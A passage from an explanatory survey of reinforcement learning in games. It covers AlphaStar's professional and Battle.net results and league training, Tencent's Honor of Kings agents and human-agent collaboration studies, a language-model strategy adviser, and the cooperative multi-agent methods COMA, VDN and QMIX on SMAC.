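In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar, trained for up to 14 days in a simpler league, beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. A week later it beat another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by the same score. DeepMind's January post *AlphaStar* (2019) announced both results and called AlphaStar the first AI to defeat a top professional StarCraft player. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg.

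Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that the professionals played 11 agents, including one in a later exhibition. They therefore faced a new opponent in every game and could not use what they had learned about the previous one.

### The dispute over clicks and camera

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported an average APM of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's hotkeys had inflated his APM and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

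Korzekwa examined those bursts in the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 APM over five seconds and MaNa at 615. But MaNa peaked early in the game, by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar peaked in combat, giving precise orders to individual units. In 15 replays of professional matches, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa.

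Korzekwa thought that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but warned that the comparison depended on his judgement of which actions were part of combat. A StarCraft player commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* objected that people can click fast enough to control individual units, but cannot work out the right orders in time. If the player was right, part of AlphaStar's advantage was fast thinking, which a limit on clicks would not remove.

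According to Boing Boing, the critic Pietikäinen suggested that AlphaStar had copied people's habit of needless clicking, and that DeepMind had loosened the speed limit because it could not train the habit away. The final version is evidence against this, because it also learned from human replays and played well under a tighter limit. Canaan and colleagues cite a different defence by Huang, who thought it good for an agent to exploit its strengths if the aim is to solve real-world problems. That is reasonable for a practical tool, but it does not help show whether AlphaStar had the better strategy.

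The other complaint was that AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once, while a person has to move the camera and remember what is happening elsewhere. DeepMind trained a version that used a camera for seven days, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition match in January. According to Korzekwa, MaNa exploited the agent's obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. The camera may have caused this failure, but the agent had also trained for only half as long as those that had beaten MaNa. Korzekwa could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same weakness and that MaNa had needed six games to find it.

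DeepMind changed both conditions for the final system. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. The game's own counter could count each action as up to three, so the limit allowed bursts of 22 × 12 × 3 = 792 actions per minute (APM). On Battle.net, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective APM, depending on its race, compared with 165 to 205 for people. Its peaks were lower than human players' peaks, but those can come from holding down a key to repeat an order.

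A training experiment gives better evidence that the final system did not depend on speed. Halving the action limit lowered an agent's Elo rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents without a limit spent their training refining how they fought instead of learning varied strategies.

### The Battle.net test

AlphaStar played on Blizzard's European server against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which of their opponents was AlphaStar. The matchmaking system chose its opponents and selected maps from four of the seven then in use. The final version played 30 games with each race, using several accounts to avoid being identified.

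| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Share of players below it | All games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the top league, and were on average higher than those of 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* described AlphaStar as beating "all but the very best humans".

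The ratings are less exact than they look. Vinyals and colleagues calculated them from a model in which a player rated r beats one rated rᵢ with probability of about

Φ((r − rᵢ)/568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With evenly matched opponents, this implies a standard error of about 130 points after 30 games. As a check on their method, they also calculated TLO's rating from his 200 latest matches and got 6,334. AlphaStar's Protoss rating was therefore too close to TLO's to say which was stronger, while its Zerg rating was about 500 points lower.

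### What human data and the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss as the only race. In the first set, they added the uses of human data one at a time.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
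| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies (z) | 1,540 |

On this scale, the "very easy" built-in AI scored 418, so the agent trained without human data could not match even that script. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Adding a penalty for moving away from that policy raised the score by another 380 points.

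Another set of runs compared leagues with different types of agents. A league of main agents alone produced a main agent rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues used a rating formula with e in place of the usual 10, so the total gain of 284 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−284/400)), or 67 per cent, for the main agent from the full league against the one from the league of main agents alone.

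The exploiters had a larger effect on how easily an opponent could exploit the league. Vinyals and colleagues measured this by calculating the expected result when two populations each chose their best mixture of agents. The score was 6 per cent for main agents alone, 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter.

### Why the average hides a weakness

Suppose a main agent wins 80 per cent of its games against each of 99 players and 10 per cent against one exploiter, for an average of 79.3 per cent. Learning to win half its games against the exploiter would raise the average only to 79.7 per cent, so training to maximise the average gives the agent little reward for fixing this weakness. But a human opponent who discovers the exploiter's strategy can use it in every game.

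Prioritised selection gives the agent more training against the player that exploits its weakness. With k = 2, the 99 ordinary players have a total weight of 99 × 0.04 = 3.96 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.81, so the agent plays 17 per cent of its games against the exploiter, compared with 1 per cent under equal selection. But this works only if the league already contains the exploiter, and a player trained to beat everyone is unlikely to specialise in one opponent's flaw.

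Self-play shows the same gap between average and worst-case performance. In the Protoss experiments, an agent trained by self-play alone was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also used prioritised selection. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other agent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later project on learning from recorded games, accordingly reports a measure based on an agent's lowest win rate as well as an Elo rating.

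In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. This difference is too large to be explained by main agents being a minority of the players. If they made up a quarter of the league, about one in 64 of all possible trios would contain only main agents, but only about one in 15,000 of the cycles did. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they do not seem to have cycled through the same strategies.

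### How many opponents are enough?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a common shape. If strategies are stacked by strength, and the width at each height represents how many of them form cycles, the stack resembles a spinning top. It is widest in the middle because there are many more ways to play at a mediocre level than to play superbly or lose to everyone.

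"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games like StarCraft contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through harmless moves while either side can still win. Then there are 2ⁿ strategies that can be made to beat one another in any pattern, including a single long cycle. Each strategy signals its number through its first moves, reads its opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a prepared table. At 60 moves a second and one bit per move, ten minutes of StarCraft allows 36,000 bits. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof does not show that good strategies form long cycles.

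A second theorem is more relevant to the league. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into clusters. The top cluster contains the strategies in the game's Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. They then remove those strategies, find the equilibrium of the rest to get the next cluster, and repeat. If a training population contains a whole cluster, any new agent that beats every member must belong to a higher one, because some mixture of the cluster's strategies at least ties with everything at its own level or below. This guarantee doesn't hold if the population contains only part of the cluster.

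This suggests why human replays and the league worked well together. Imitation starts the agents above the widest part of the spinning top, where they need fewer kinds of opponent to keep improving, and exploiters help supply the kinds they still need. In experiments with small board games, Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations cycled through strategies, while nearly all populations above a critical size reached the strongest ones.

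The evidence for the shape is weaker in StarCraft. The 900 agents in AlphaStar's league form a spinning top, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the training method distorted it. Early agents lose to everyone partly because later agents trained to beat them, and the early agents could not adapt in response. Human games avoid this problem. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycles at middling win rates, as the theory predicts.

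Later researchers have used AlphaStar's results to test other population methods. *A-PSRO* (2023) classes the results as a game with a strong transitive part, which fits the scarcity of cycles among main agents. PSRO stands for policy space response oracles, a related approach that repeatedly trains a new agent against a mixture of existing ones. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to make this approach work without simulating games.

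### Objections to the Grandmaster result

AlphaStar's dependence on human replays limits where its method can apply. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a large number of demonstrations, which many problems lack. Their experiment does not prove that StarCraft II is impossible to learn without demonstrations, because the runs were short and the game gave a reward only for the final result. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games, but it had shaped rewards and far more frequent feedback.

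The Battle.net test also favoured the agent because AlphaStar's opponents rarely knew whom they were playing and had little chance of a rematch, so they could not study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues say that they designed the test to estimate strength under stable conditions and that it does not measure how well AlphaStar withstands repeated play. In Quake and Dota 2, repeated play exposed the agents' weaknesses.

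Players found weaknesses in AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes replays in which an opponent believed to be AlphaStar trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept to a failing strategy. Some of these games may have involved weaker versions from the middle of training. But MaNa, commenting on the final system in DeepMind's October post, said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

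Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 strategies that the league had not trained against, including early attacks with defensive buildings and early flying units. The main agents did better against these strategies as training went on, but the opponents using them were also AlphaStar agents. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a finite population can always miss part of a cycle, so an agent that beats its whole league may still lose to a strategy that no exploiter found.

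TLO judged the final limits fair and said AlphaStar's control did not feel superhuman, but he had advised DeepMind on those limits and was a co-author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues report no series against the world's best players under the final conditions. A series with enough games for the players to adapt would have tested how strong AlphaStar was and how well league training had removed its weaknesses.

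## Honor of Kings: more heroes and human teammates

OpenAI Five could play only 17 heroes. Tencent trained a system that could play 40 heroes in Honor of Kings, a mobile MOBA it publishes, and later tested how well its agents worked with human teammates. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes the game as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer skills per hero and shorter matches. The structure is otherwise similar, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy's base.

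Tencent began with one-on-one matches in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019), using 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics cards to generate about 500 years of play per hero every day. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to full teams.

### Counting line-ups

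A line-up consists of the ten heroes in a match and their division into two teams. With n heroes available, the number of line-ups is

C(n, 10) × C(10, 5),

where C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten heroes and C(10, 5) = 252 is the number of ways to divide them between the two sides.

| Heroes available | Line-ups | Possible pairs of teammates |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4,900,896 | 136 |
| 40 | 213,610,453,056 | 780 |
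| 113 | about 1.56 × 10¹⁶ | 6,328 |

A policy trained on a few line-ups may fail on others because the best way to play a hero depends on the other nine heroes in the match. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Ming Shiyin, who strengthens his teammates' normal attacks and so pairs well with the marksman Hou Yi. A network that has only played Hou Yi beside Ming Shiyin might start fights that Hou Yi cannot win without him.

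Going from 17 to 40 heroes multiplies the number of possible line-ups by more than 40,000 but the number of hero pairs by less than six. This helps a network that can apply what it learns about pairs to new line-ups. The difficulty is learning about every hero and pair at once, from random line-ups, while the other players' policies are also changing.

### From four teachers to one network

Ye and colleagues divided training into three phases. They first split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and formed two teams from each group, choosing teams that had each won about half the time in records of human games. A separate teacher network learned each of these four match-ups through self-play.

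In the second phase, a larger network, the student, learned from all four teachers. This is called policy distillation. The student plays the teachers' match-ups, and training pushes its action probabilities, q, towards the teacher's, p, by minimising the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a).

If the teacher would attack with probability 0.8 and retreat with probability 0.2, a student that gives each option 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Matching the teacher exactly gives the minimum, 0.50. The student also learns to reproduce the teacher's estimates of future reward. This guidance comes at every step and provides far more information than the result of a match would. Because the student plays the games, the guidance also covers what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes.

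The distilled student was slightly weaker than its teachers and had trained with only 80 of the 780 possible pairs of teammates, since each hero had always played with the same four others. In the third phase, it therefore continued training through self-play with random line-ups from the whole hero pool.

| Heroes | Training method | Teachers | Distillation | Random line-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
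| 20 | random line-ups throughout | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | three phases | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | random line-ups throughout | – | – | over 480 hours | not finished |
| 40 | three phases | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

Each run used 320 graphics cards and 35,000 processors. With 40 heroes, the network trained on random line-ups throughout was still 400 Elo points below the target after 480 hours, where the target was the rating of a network that had specialised in only ten heroes. The three phases helped much less with 20 heroes, so their benefit seems to grow with the size of the pool.

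Ye and colleagues also changed PPO, because its clipping does not limit the effect of a bad action that has become much more likely. If the advantage is −2 and the action's probability has risen fivefold, the objective is −10, and a few such cases can dominate an update. These cases are more common when the data come from many machines running different versions of the network. The new version, dual-clip PPO, stops the objective from falling below three times the advantage, which is −6 in this example. Experience that would fall below this floor no longer affects the update. Both this change and splitting the estimate of future reward into five parts (resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on buildings, and winning) improved the final agent.

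### Choosing the heroes

In the draft, the first team picks one hero, the second picks two, the first picks two, and so on until each has five. OpenAI could evaluate every possible line-up of its 17 heroes, but the 213 billion line-ups here make that impractical.

Ye and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the draft, concentrating on the promising ones. The search uses two small networks. One, trained on 30 million games that the agents played against themselves, predicts which team will win with a complete line-up. The other estimates the value of an unfinished draft, so the search does not have to complete every draft. In tests of 1,000 matches per pair of methods, teams drafted this way won 86 per cent of games against randomly chosen teams and 68 per cent against teams of the heroes with the highest individual win rates. The second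 result suggests that it helped to account for how heroes work together and against each other.

Professional matches are often a series of three or five games in which a team cannot use the same hero twice, so picking a strong hero now may weaken the team in a later game. Chen and colleagues extended the search to whole series by maximising the sum of the predicted win rates, and report that this beat earlier drafting methods. However, maximising the sum does not always maximise the chance of winning the series. In a best-of-three series, win rates of 80, 80 and 0 per cent give a 64 per cent chance of winning the series, while three win rates of 53.3 per cent have the same sum but give a 55 per cent chance.

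### Results against professionals and the public

| Opponents | Dates in 2020 | Games | Won by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional teams | 13 February to 30 April | 42 | 40 (95.2%) |
| Top-ranked members of the public | 1 to 5 May | 642,047 | 627,280 (97.7%) |

An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 games against professional teams. Ye and colleagues encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies over ten weeks, so these matches tested robustness better than OpenAI Five's two games against OG. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate is still wide, from 83.8 to 99.4 per cent.

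In the public test, people could play as often as they liked, and Tencent gave winners a title and in-game rewards. The AI lost 14,767 games. It is unclear from the overall win rate whether many players won occasionally or a few found a weakness and kept using it, as one team may have done when it beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row.

The agents averaged 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top players, and responded in 193 milliseconds, so faster clicking probably doesn't explain their success. Precision may have helped, since the agents received exact values from the game engine.

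The agents also seldom followed the usual human practice of sending a marksman and a warrior to the two outer lanes and a mage to the middle. A professional coach called how the agents shared resources "a bit weird but effective". His team copied parts of the approach and gained slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game.

The system could play 40 of the 101 heroes that the game had in October 2020. Tencent's later studies with human teammates used a pool of more than 100 heroes.

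### Testing unfamiliar heroes and opponents

In 2022 Tencent and university researchers released a free research version of the game. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a test of generalisation. It has 20 heroes and only one-against-one matches, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of hero and opponent. The researchers left out team modes because cooperation would have made generalisation harder to measure. With one graphics card and 128 processor cores, an agent took about six hours to learn to beat the scripted bot.

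Wei and colleagues trained an agent to play the mage Diaochan against a scripted Diaochan, then tested it with one of the two heroes changed. The agent won about 90 per cent of games in the match-up it had trained on, but far fewer against most other heroes. It also did much worse when it controlled a different hero, which is less surprising because the same button then triggers a different skill.

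Training one agent on five match-ups and distilling five specialists into one network both helped, but the Diaochan agent still never beat two of the heroes. Some of its best results were against heroes from the five training match-ups, so those results are not evidence of generalisation.

An agent can also specialise too much in exploiting one opponent's weaknesses. Agent A trained against the scripted bot, and agent B trained against a frozen copy of A.

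| Match | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A against the scripted bot | 91% |
| B against A | 100% |
| B against the scripted bot | 81% |

B's win rate against the bot also varied much more between runs. Wei and colleagues recommend Elo ratings as a better overall measure, and rate A at 2,372 and B at 1,186. Under the usual formula, that gap means A should beat B 99.9 per cent of the time, but B won every game. A single rating cannot describe these results, as was also true of the StarCraft bots of 2011.

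According to Tencent's *Why Honor of Kings is the Ideal Competition Arena* (2022), student teams had competed in two contests on the game, the second in multi-agent learning. *Mini Honor of Kings* (2024) is a lightweight environment for multi-agent research.

### Agents that send and receive commands

Tencent had a practical reason to study human teammates, because by 2020 it had developed an AI to take over for players who lost their connection. The strongest agents were not obviously suited to this, since they had learned to play with copies of themselves. In *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out that such agents lack variety in how they play, so human partners have to adapt to them.

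Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, gave agents a way to communicate with people. Players already signal their plans by dragging a button to a place on the minimap. The researchers converted these signals into commands that specify a place (one of 144 squares), something to do there, and a time limit of 20 seconds. Agents could send commands in the same form.

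One network learned from human games to propose commands. A second learned to carry them out, with an extra reward for moving closer to the chosen square. A third, the selector, chose the command with the highest expected reward. Agents used only the location from a person's command and chose their own actions there. A player who signalled an attack on a dragon could therefore bring an agent to it but not make the agent attack.

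Thirty people took part, half from the top 1 per cent of players and half from the top 30 per cent. They did not know which kind of agent they were playing with. Their opponents were always five agents without communication, about as strong as the 2020 system. The table shows how often the mixed teams won.

| Agent teammates | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
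|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Follow a random command | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Use the selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Five agents without communication would win half their games against an identical team, so replacing one of them with a top-30-per-cent player reduced the team's wins by more than half. The selector recovered part of this loss. Random commands gave poor results, so agents also need to judge which commands to follow.

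The selector agents followed 73 per cent of the commands from stronger players and 61 per cent of those from weaker players. Stronger players followed 79 per cent of the agents' commands, and weaker players followed 73 per cent. The teams may have won more often because the agents followed players' commands or because they told weaker players where to go, but these results do not show which mattered more.

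### Does winning make a good partner?

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues first asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. More players chose a high personal score, which the game uses to name the most valuable player, than chose winning. Players also wanted to take part in more of the team's fights, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

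Agents rewarded whenever their human teammate achieved one of these goals followed the person around for the whole match and lost far more often. They had a credit assignment problem, because they received rewards for goals the person would have achieved anyway.

The solution was to estimate first how well the person would do alongside the original agent. If V₀(s) is that estimate in situation s, the gain from action a is

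Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀(s),

where Gᴴ is the person's future reward. If someone would normally earn 5 and the agent's help raises this to 6, the gain is 1. If they earn 5 anyway, the gain is zero. Training encouraged only actions with a positive gain. Half of the training games had no human player, real or simulated, so that the agents would not forget how to win.

Thirty players then tried both kinds of agent without knowing which was which.

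| Result for the human player | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, helpful agents | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| Personal score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Share of fights joined | 41% | 59% | 46% | 58% |
| Resources | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |

If participants divided their 20 matches evenly between the two agents, each win rate comes from 150 games, too few to distinguish these drops from chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games, so some real decline is likely.

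The higher personal scores are unsurprising because the researchers trained the helpful agents to raise them. The players' ratings are better evidence. Players preferred the helpful agents overall to the original ones, which were trained to win, even though they won less often with the helpful agents. In one match, an original agent competed with its human teammate for a monster that gives resources, while a helpful agent left it for the person. Each team in this study had only one human player, so the agents never had to choose between people who wanted the same monster.

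### A language model as strategic adviser

In *Think in Games*, Liao, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give a player strategic advice with reasons, which signals on a minimap cannot convey. The model reads a text description of everything the player can see and chooses from 40 actions, such as pushing the top lane or defending the base, but the player still controls the hero.

Most of the models first learned from answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model. They then trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. For each position, the model writes several answers. An answer earns 1 if its action matches what the player in a recorded game did, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

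Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If one answer in four matches, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three each get −0.58. If all four match or none does, the model learns nothing about which action to choose.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (GRPO only) | 66.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.9% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | – |

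These percentages measure how often the models agreed with the recorded players. Each of the seven is a whole number out of 75, 76 or 77, rounded to two decimal places (90.91 per cent is 70 out of 77, for example), which suggests that the test had only about 77 positions. If so, Qwen3-14B beat DeepSeek-R1 by about three answers.

The model's choices never changed what happened in a match, although Liao and colleagues describe the training as direct interaction with the game. Half of the recorded games were losses, so some of the actions treated as correct may have been mistakes. The model's agreement with past players therefore does not show that a team would win more often by following its advice.

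The improvement carried over only partly to open questions about a position. After training, Qwen2.5-32B gave fully correct answers to 40 per cent of the questions that depended closely on the game state, up from 30 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The explanations can also be wrong even when the advice is reasonable. In one example, a model sensibly recommended attacking a weakened tower with a nearby teammate, but its explanation was based on the player's team being outnumbered, although both sides had three heroes left.

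## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge: one decision-maker per unit

AlphaStar controls its whole army with one network, so no unit has to predict what the others will do. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each unit is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings, and the units must win a battle together. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, presented SMAC as a common test for cooperative learning, a field in which researchers had often compared methods on one-off problems of their own. They did not intend it as training for the full game.

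### Battles without an economy

In SMAC, two small armies start close together on a StarCraft II map and fight, without gathering resources or building anything. Learning agents control between 2 and 27 units on one side, and the built-in AI controls the other at its "very difficult" setting. The agents win if they kill every enemy within a time limit. SMAC has 14 maps. A training run takes 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card, so a small university group can run many experiments.

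An agent sees everything within a radius of 9 but can shoot only within a radius of 6. For each visible ally or enemy, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. A teammate out of sight looks the same as a dead one, and agents cannot send each other messages. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within range. Including a "do nothing" action for dead units, there are six actions plus one for each enemy, or 70 on the map with 64 enemies.

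In StarCraft, units normally shoot back automatically when attacked, and a unit ordered to attack a distant enemy walks there by itself. SMAC switches off the automatic response for the learning agents and allows attacks only on enemies already in range. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) had used similar restrictions in the original StarCraft. In its tests, a script that sent five marines forward to concentrate their fire won 98 per cent of battles with full vision but 66 per cent with the restrictions.

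All agents receive the same reward. It grows with the damage they inflict and includes bonuses of 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC then scales the total to a maximum of about 20. If the built-in AI is treated as part of the environment, each battle is a Dec-POMDP.

### Tactics the maps call for

One basic tactic is to focus fire on one enemy at a time. Suppose four units face two enemies that each take eight shots to kill. If all four shoot at the same enemy, it dies after two volleys and the other after four, so the enemies fire six shots in total. If the four split into pairs, both enemies survive until the fourth volley and fire eight shots in total. Too many units firing at a nearly dead enemy wastes shots, so the agents also have to judge when to switch targets.

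On another map, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which have to get close to strike. The zealots would win if the stalkers stood still, so the stalkers have to keep retreating and turning back to shoot, a tactic called kiting, for at least 100 time steps. Kiting is hard to discover because it earns little reward until late in the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn it, although a network without memory was enough on an easier map.

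The corridor map sets six zealots against 24 zerglings, small creatures that win by surrounding their opponents. The zealots have to stand side by side in a narrow passage so that the zerglings can reach them from only one direction. A lone zealot in the passage achieves little, so its agent has little reason to go there until its teammates do.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

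During a battle, an agent must act only on its own history of observations and actions, but training takes place in a simulator, which can supply much more information. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use every agent's history and the full state s, including the position and health of all units. The policy it produces for agent i, πⁱ(aⁱ | hⁱ), must still depend only on that agent's history hⁱ. AlphaStar's training similarly gave its value network the opponent's observations.

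The simplest way to use the full state, learning the value of every joint action and picking the best, quickly becomes impossible as teams grow. When 27 marines face 30, each marine has 36 options, so the team has 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions. Even if a computer could search them all, no marine would have access to the full state during a battle. The methods below differ in how they connect the team's result to choices each agent can make alone.

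### Independent learners

Independent Q-learning ignores the problem and treats teammates as part of the environment. Agent i learns a value Qᵢ(hⁱ, aⁱ), its estimate of the future reward after taking action aⁱ. Training moves this estimate towards

yᵢ = r + γ max_b Qᵢ(hⁱ′, b),

where r is the team's reward, hⁱ′ is the agent's next history and b ranges over its possible actions.

If a marine wanders off while its teammates kill an enemy, this rule gives wandering the same credit as shooting. The method also isn't guaranteed to settle on a good policy, because the teammates keep learning too. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a related failure called the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do useful work and another learns to do little.

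### COMA: comparing an action with the alternatives

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, tries to isolate each agent's contribution. During training, a central critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of the joint action a in state s. The advantage of agent i's action is then

Aⁱ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πⁱ(b | hⁱ) Q(s, (b, a⁻ⁱ)),

where a⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. The sum is the value the team could expect if agent i chose again from its current policy.

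Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 if a marine shoots a wounded enemy, 6 if it shoots a healthy one and 4 if it retreats. If the marine chooses these actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average predicted return is 7.6. Shooting the wounded enemy therefore has an advantage of +2.4, and retreating has an advantage of −3.6. If a teammate's mistake lowers all three predictions by 3, the advantages do not change, so the marine is not penalized for the mistake.

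An older approach, difference rewards, estimates one agent's contribution to the team's reward by simulating each step again with that agent's action replaced. This requires a simulator that can return to any state, which StarCraft does not offer. COMA uses a critic instead of the extra simulations. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for each action one agent could take, so it does not need an output for every joint action.

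Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four battles in the original StarCraft. It won an average of 87, 81, 82 and 47 per cent of games, compared with 83, 71, 76 and 39 per cent for a version with a central critic but no counterfactual comparison. On the last map, which mixed two types of unit, the simple focus-fire script did better than both, winning 63 per cent.

### VDN: adding the agents' values

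Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, express the team's value as a sum:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h¹, a¹) + Q₂(h², a²) + … + Qₙ(hⁿ, aⁿ).

Training compares only the sum of the agents' terms with a target that combines the team's reward and the best value at the next step. Over many battles, each term comes to reflect the part of the result that varies with that agent's actions. Because the terms are separate, the agents maximise the sum when each picks the action with its own highest value. The 27 marines compare 27 × 36 = 972 values in total instead of 10⁴².

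VDN's sum cannot express how one agent's action changes the value of another's. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum fits these numbers, and the closest one values the best outcome at 6.5. Before this game, the first agent chooses whether the team will play it or another game that always earns 7. VDN therefore chooses the other game, and the team earns 7 instead of 8.

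### QMIX: a team value that never falls

Rashid and colleagues noticed that a sum is stricter than necessary. The agents can still choose separately as long as the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

If this holds and every agent picks its own highest value, no other combination can have a higher team value. QMIX enforces the condition with a mixing network, which takes the agents' values q = (Q₁, …, Qₙ) and computes

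Q_tot = w₂ · f(W₁q + b₁) + b₂,

where f is an increasing function. The weights W₁ and w₂ cannot be negative, while b₁ and b₂ can have either sign.

Other small networks compute these weights from the full state. A healer's value can therefore matter a lot when its teammates are wounded and very little when they are all healthy. Training pushes Q_tot towards

y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′, s′),

with the maximum over next joint actions a′, which is easy to find because each agent can maximise separately. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the better branch.

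### A game that QMIX gets wrong

QMIX cannot represent situations where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The table shows the payoffs and the team values that QMIX learned.

| Agent 1's choice | Payoff if agent 2 plays A | B | C | QMIX's value if agent 2 plays A | B | C |
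|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 | −8.08 | −8.08 | −8.08 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Whether A or B is better for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 2 plays A, A yields 8 and B yields −12, but if agent 2 plays B, A yields −12 and B yields 0. QMIX must give agent 1 a single value for each action, and the action with the higher value must have a joint estimate at least as high as the other's whatever agent 2 does. Either ranking therefore contradicts the payoffs for one of agent 2's actions.

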